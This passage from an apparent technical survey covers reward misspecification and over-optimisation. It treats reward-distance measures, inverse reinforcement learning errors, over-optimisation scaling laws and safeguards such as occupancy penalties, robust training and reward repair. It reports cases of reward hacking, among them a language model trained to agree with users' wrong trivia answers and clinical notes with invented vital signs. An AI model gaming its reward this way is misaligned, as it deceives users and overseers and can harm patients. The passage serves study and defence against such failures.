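The estimates are in the right order, but an exact distance of 0.90 would allow a loss of 80 per cent of the range on the disk, although the real loss here is zero. Skalse and colleagues attribute the overestimate to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values, but that does not explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Noise that differs between the two reward functions would explain both errors, because it weakens their correlation and pulls every distance towards 1.41. Estimates of this quality can rank candidate reward functions, but they cannot show that a learned objective is safe to optimise.

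### Sparse data and a missing true reward

Engineers often have rewards for only a small part of the possible transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of a starting square and a destination. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC's averages require rewards for many of the other transitions, which the data don't contain. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the correction so that it tolerates such gaps. They set STARC aside because estimating a value function can take as much computation as training a policy, and comparing rewards directly is supposed to avoid that computation.

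They tested SRRD in seven settings, including the computer game StarCraft II and hospital records. In one experiment they inferred a reward function from each agent's behaviour and identified the agent by finding the most similar reward functions. SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards from the same agent than between rewards from different agents. This use needs no true reward, because it compares inferred rewards only with each other, and it gives no information about regret.

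To bound regret, engineers need the true reward or something known to be close to it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends these distances for offline evaluation when the data include true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest otherwise using a carefully built stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, then the learned reward is within 0.3 of the true reward. Someone still has to show that the stand-in is that close to the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods, since a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. But models trained on answers from the same mistaken judges could share their errors.

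### Small mistakes in inverse reinforcement learning

STARC also makes it possible to study a learning method without running it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examined how far an inferred reward can be from the true one if the learner's model of how people act is slightly wrong. They halve the STARC distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 then corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, at which the loss for the worst pair of policies on the disk is 87 per cent of the range.

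Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how consistently they choose the better action. An error in β is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. For example, if the learner assumes twice the correct β, it infers rewards half as large.

An error in the discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if it is wrong by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The cause is shaping. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and its inferred reward includes 900 points for entering a roundabout and −1,000 for leaving it on the next step. Because the penalty comes one step later, it counts as 900 and cancels the bonus. These two terms don't change the behaviour that the learner expects, so demonstrations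 cannot rule them out. But with the demonstrator's real discount factor of 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and each visit loses 10 points. If everything else in the task is worth about 1 point, a controller that optimises this reward at 0.91 will give up almost anything else in the task to avoid the roundabout.

The same limit applies to any error in the assumed dynamics, this time because of redistribution. If an action is assumed to lead to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 for reaching them average zero. If the real probabilities are 51 and 49 per cent, the action earns an average of 20 points instead of zero.

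Small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. With β equal to 1, a person who values one of two options 0.01 points more than the other chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time. If the recorded frequency is 49.75 per cent, the learner infers the opposite preference, and the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that no model of behaviour in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can exclude such errors. In this example the person loses at most 0.01 points, but this is the full difference in value between the options, so the range-normalised loss is also 1.

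Even if we correctly assume that people act optimally, their demonstrations show only which behaviour is best, and reward functions that share an optimal policy can rank other behaviours differently. Demonstrations therefore cannot guarantee that the learned reward function is closer to the true one than some minimum distance.

These results describe the worst case over all possible reward functions. The roundabout example depends on rewards a thousand times larger than any others in the task, and a learner that penalises large rewards might never produce them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions could avoid some of the failures, as long as the true reward remains in the set.

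The assumptions are certainly wrong to some degree. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people do not discount the future at a constant rate. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them.

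## How regret changes as the learned objective is optimised harder

The distance between two reward functions is fixed, but training can stop anywhere between random behaviour and perfect optimisation. Each stopping point gives a different controller with its own regret. A learned objective therefore has no regret by itself, and a regret figure applies only to a controller produced by a particular method and amount of optimisation.

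As optimisation continues, the learned score keeps rising, but the true value often rises and then falls. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It usually goes that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### A path that turns at the boundary

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a shape with flat faces, and training moves that point towards higher learned scores. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) from the previous section works the same way in two dimensions. The true value of a point is x + 0.1y, and its learned score is x − 0.1y.

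Suppose training starts at the centre and always moves in the direction that raises the learned score fastest. It first follows the learned reward to the right-hand edge, at (1, −0.1). The two rewards are only 11.4 degrees apart, so true value rises too, from 0 to 0.99. At the edge, x cannot increase, and the only way to raise the learned score is to move down the edge. This lowers y, so true value falls, reaching 0.9 at the corner (1, −1), where the learned score is highest.

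The table gives range-normalised regret along this path and along two others.

| Achievable points | Learned reward | At the centre | On reaching the edge | At the learned optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, −0.1) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Square | (1, 0.308) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Tall rectangle | (1, −0.1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the rectangle, full optimisation cancels the whole improvement. In the second row, true value rises throughout optimisation, even though the learned reward is as far from the true reward as in the first row.

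True value can fall along a boundary only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and a line perpendicular to that boundary. The angle to the perpendicular is 5.7 degrees in the first row and 17.1 degrees in the second, so true value falls only on the first path. A real task has many boundaries, and true value may start to fall whenever the path turns onto a new one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on a path of steepest ascent, the gain in learned score per unit of distance never increases. Later stretches of the path are therefore closer to a right angle with the learned reward, so they are more likely to lower true value.

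### How often true value fell

Karwowski and colleagues varied the amount of optimisation in two ways. In the first method, the controller receives a bonus of α times the entropy of its action probabilities, which encourages random behaviour. In the second, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value under the learned reward. In both, a large α gives nearly random behaviour, and the controller approaches the optimum for the learned reward as α approaches zero.

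They measure the fall by the normalised drop height. Scale true value so that the worst policy has 0 and the best has 1. The drop height is then the highest true value reached at any level of optimisation minus the true value at full optimisation, so

final regret = regret at the peak + drop height

In the first row of the table, the drop height is 0.04, but even a drop height of zero is compatible with almost any regret. For example, if true value climbs steadily to 0.3 and stays there, the drop height is zero but the regret is 0.7.

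The experiments covered 30,400 combinations of environment, reward functions and settings. The environments were small grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. For each environment, the researchers drew two random reward functions, treated one as true, and made ten learned rewards by blending the two in different proportions. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true value rose and then fell as the learned reward was optimised harder. Drops were less common when the angle between the rewards was small, and less severe when the controller gave little weight to future rewards. The figure of 19.3 per cent depends on this mix of random rewards, so it does not estimate how often this happens with an objective fitted to people's comparisons.

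### Stopping before the fall

If engineers know that the true reward is within an angle θ of the learned one, they can stop before any fall is possible. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the learned reward. The true reward could be a further θ away from the step, so the step might lower true value if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. This gives the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. Stop as soon as

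gain in learned value / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R̂‖

where the distance is between occupancy measures and ‖R̂‖ is the norm of the learned reward, without the parts that affect no ranking of policies. At 11.4 degrees, sin θ is about 0.2, so training stops once a step gains less than 20 per cent of the largest possible gain per unit of distance. On the path with learned reward (1, −0.1), moving down the edge gains only 10 per cent, so training stops at the edge and avoids the fall. With (1, 0.308), moving up the edge gains 29 per cent, and training continues to the best corner.

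Avoiding a fall differs from minimising regret. An engineer who has learned (1, −0.1) knows only that the true reward is at most 11.4 degrees away, so it could be (1, 0.1) on one side or (1, −0.308) on the other.

| True reward | Regret after stopping at the edge | Regret at the learned optimum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| (1, −0.308) | 0.11 | 0 |

Stopping early ensures that true value does not fall under either reward. If all the possible true rewards have the same norm, it also gives the highest worst-case true value of any point in the square. But full optimisation has lower worst-case regret, 0.09 compared with 0.11, and lower average regret if the two rewards are equally likely. The stopping rule prevents losses of true value but does not account for the further gains that the controller misses by stopping.

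The experiments show the same trade-off. The rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10 per cent in randomly generated environments to 44 per cent in grids with a cliff, and was about 26 per cent over all the runs. Some runs had a negative loss because stopping early left them with more true reward, so the losses seem to be measured against full optimisation. If so, early stopping increased average regret in every type of environment. This is not surprising, since only about a fifth of the runs had a drop to prevent. Even in those runs, the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to the results suggests that stopping early increases true reward only when the drop is more than about 21 per cent of the range, though the results vary a lot around the line.

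They also give an upper limit on regret. When both rewards have a norm of 1,

regret ≤ diameter of the achievable set − distance travelled × cos θ

For the square, this limit is 1.84 at the stopping point, while the actual regret is 0.11. The limit gets worse the earlier training stops. In practice, engineers would also have to choose θ and estimate occupancy measures, which is demanding in a large environment. If their θ is smaller than the real angle, true value may fall as far as it would without the rule.

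### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 per cent of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

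They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. If R is the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Since R is the gain over the original model, −R is the regret against that model. The curves do not show how far even the peak is from the best possible gold score.

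Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score and reduced the fall that followed, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods.

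The optimiser's curse cannot by itself explain the fall in true value. Suppose the learned score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer with a learned score one point higher is worth half a point more on average, so selecting harder never lowers the average true value. For it to fall, the errors must have a different distribution or be worse in the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

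### What newer measurements show

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of optimisation methods applied while a model is answering. Besides rising and then falling, true reward under these methods can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors in the learned objective relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

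The problem persists in recent models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Reward models that reason before they score an answer do better on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers optimise a language model against them.

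Over-optimisation can also start quickly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a cheap reward model to imitate a more expensive expert model. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every round, even though each update to the reward model had brought it back into agreement with the expert. The reward model was much more robust when it also learned from the expert's written feedback.

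*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the damage can be. The language model Qwen3.8-27B chose between two answers to a trivia question, the correct one and a wrong one that the user had said they believed. A second copy of the model was told to judge the answers and reward agreement with the user. Optimisation raised the rate at which the model chose the wrong answer from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. The researchers calculated the optimised probabilities exactly, so faulty training cannot be the cause. But they made the judge flawed on purpose, so the experiment does not show how common such errors are.

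Developers still cannot predict how much more feedback they would need to avoid the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a formula for its effect.

### When the controller does worse than the reference

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy. A learned reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of r, greater than zero, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the reference:

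J(π) < J(π_ref)

This means the policy has positive regret against the reference. Requiring a positive correlation excludes objectives that were never plausible, such as the negative of the true reward. The learned and true rewards may still differ by any amount in states that the reference policy never visits. In the traffic example, average speed and commuting time are closely related when people drive normally, but not when automated cars block the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

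By this definition, a fall in true value is not always reward hacking. If the reference policy is the centre of the square, fully optimising (1, −0.1) lowers true value from 0.99 to 0.9, which is still far above the reference policy's value of 0.

A policy can also have a large regret without reward hacking. In one simulation, a controller sets lockdown levels during a pandemic, using a learned reward that leaves out the political cost. The reference policy had a true reward of −12.26, the best policy trained with a safeguard reached −10.24, and a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65. The safeguarded policy therefore has a regret of at least 7.59 against the true optimum. It improved on the reference policy by 2.02, only 21 per cent of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward.

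### Penalising departures from the reference

As a safeguard, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the new policy for visiting states and actions that the reference policy rarely visits. They measure its departure from the reference by the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state-action pair. The divergence is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. A value of 1 means that the new policy visits these pairs, on average, twice as often as the reference does.

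Let g be the policy's gain in learned value over the reference, in standard deviations of the learned reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true value, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

(1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

If r is 0.8, g is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy has to move further from the reference for the same learned gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25 and the policy might be worse than the reference. The recommended method therefore maximises the learned value minus a multiple of √χ², and the multiple is smaller when the correlation is higher. This limits regret against the true optimum only indirectly, because that regret equals the reference's regret minus the true gain.

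Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between action probabilities instead, but small changes to each action can add up over a long task. If a controller gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step, its actions stay close to the reference's, but the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

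The table converts the results into reference-normalised regret, using a policy trained on the true reward in place of the optimum. In all four tasks, the reward that serves as the learned objective was handwritten. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

| Task | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best occupancy penalty |
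|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 41.8 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Pandemic | 2.8 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Blood glucose | 19.0 | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| Tomatoes | 2.3 | 0.82 | −0.24 |

Every policy without a penalty did worse than the reference. The occupancy penalties did better than the action penalty in all four tasks, by a large margin for blood glucose and a small one for the pandemic. The negative value for the tomatoes shows that training on the true reward did not find the optimum there, so regret against the true optimum is higher than the table shows. The same may be true of the other tasks. The last column is also optimistic because it shows the best of four occupancy penalties, each at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and engineers who don't know the true reward could not make that choice.

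For a chatbot, an occupancy penalty and an action penalty are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. A larger reward model served as the true reward, and the original language model scored 16.37 on it. Optimisation without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while optimisation with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the larger reward model for comparison, because enough optimisation could exploit it too.

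### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train a policy for the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the learned one. They show that this worst reward gives a gain over the reference of

rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the example with r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 when χ² = 1, compared with 0.5 from the earlier formula. When χ² = 4, the two limits are nearly equal, at −0.24 and −0.25.

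The next table compares the robust method with the occupancy penalty. The worst-case columns give the lowest possible gain over the reference, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Task | True value: reference | True value: penalty | True value: robust | Worst case: penalty | Worst case: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
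| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method had the better worst case in all five tasks, but a lower value under the true reward in three of them. In the pandemic task, the policy trained with the occupancy penalty did worse than the reference, so the penalty failed to prevent reward hacking in this replication. The robust policy improved on the reference by only 1 point. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features reached −9.90.

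All the worst-case gains are negative, whereas keeping the reference policy would give a gain of exactly zero. So none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference, and the training did not find the policy with the best worst case. The figures also leave out states that the reference never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues had to choose r as well, and trained with values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose.

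### Repairing the learned reward

Penalties and robust training use the learned reward as it is, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct it. Their method optimises the current reward, then collects human comparisons between trajectories from the resulting policy and trajectories from the reference policy. It uses these comparisons to fit a correction, adds the correction to the original reward, and repeats the process. The comparisons therefore concentrate on behaviour that the optimiser has just found.

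If people prefer the reference's trajectory but the original reward scores the new policy's trajectory higher, a correction could either raise the reference's score or lower the new policy's. The method tends to lower the new policy's score, because many known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that score some behaviour too highly. It also avoids changing scores where the original reward already matched people's preferences. Without these two features, training was less stable and true returns were lower.

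Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, in the version they tested, a policy that stays the same for two successive rounds has a true value at least as high as the reference's. This holds because people have already compared the policy's trajectories with the reference's, and the repaired reward must match all their answers. The proof assumes that people compare every pair of possible trajectories without mistakes, judging each trajectory by how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. Like the guarantees for the penalties, the result limits regret against the reference, not against the optimum.

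In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose and the tomato robot, the repaired rewards led to policies better than the reference. The method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. Simulated judges used the true reward to supply all the answers.

The repaired rewards could also reliably train new policies from scratch, which some learned rewards had failed to do in experiments by McKinney and colleagues. For traffic and the pandemic, longer optimisation left performance the same or improved it. For blood glucose, optimising for longer than in the repair rounds eventually made the policy worse. A repair therefore has to be tested with at least as much optimisation as the final controller will receive.

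### Choosing which outputs to label

The reward-repair method needs a new training run after every round of comparisons. Dandapanthula and colleagues correct the learned reward only once, before the final optimisation, and ask which of a language model's outputs an expert should label for this purpose. They measure value as the average true reward minus KL(π‖π₀)/β, the usual penalty for leaving the original model π₀, so a larger β means harder optimisation. The comparator is the model that maximises this penalised value. If ρ is the distribution from which engineers draw the outputs for labelling, then

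regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × residual error

The residual error is the variance, under ρ, of the difference between the true reward and the corrected one. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after optimisation and its probability under ρ. Calculating it requires considering the model optimised for the corrected reward, the comparator and all the models in between.

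Suppose the original model produces a bad output 1 per cent of the time. The learned reward gives a bad output +1, the true reward gives it −1, and both give good outputs 0. With β at 5, optimisation increases the share of bad outputs to 60 per cent. If engineers label outputs from the original model, the coverage factor is 60, and eight labels have a 92 per cent chance of including no bad output. If they label good and bad outputs equally often, the factor is about 2 and that chance falls to 0.4 per cent.

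Engineers don't know in advance which outputs are bad. Envelope sampling therefore gives each output a weight equal to the highest probability it could have after optimisation for any possible true reward within an assumed distance of the learned one. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this weighting minimises the worst-case coverage factor. In practice, they generate outputs from a model optimised against the uncorrected reward and keep the less probable ones more often. The guarantee requires the true reward to be within the assumed distance, which they admit engineers usually cannot check.

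The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-4B, which wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge that scored the notes rewarded completeness, even when a note included vital signs that nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward in place of a physician. For each sampling method, the researchers had another model rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and then trained Qwen3-4B for up to 128 updates.

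| Model | Quality under the true reward | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Labels from the original model | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Labels from envelope sampling | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The model trained with envelope sampling was 0.095 higher in quality than the other trained model, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.049 to 0.150. It improved on the original model by only 0.007, so nearly all of the difference comes from avoiding the damage that training did to the other model.

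In the trivia task, optimisation raised the error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. Using 256 labels on answers sampled from the original model left the error rate above 33 per cent, while the same number from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1 per cent. In this task, the correction replaced the judge's score only for labelled answers. Envelope sampling needed about 450 draws to find every answer, while sampling from the original model needed more than 14,000 because it kept returning correct answers that the judge had already scored well enough.
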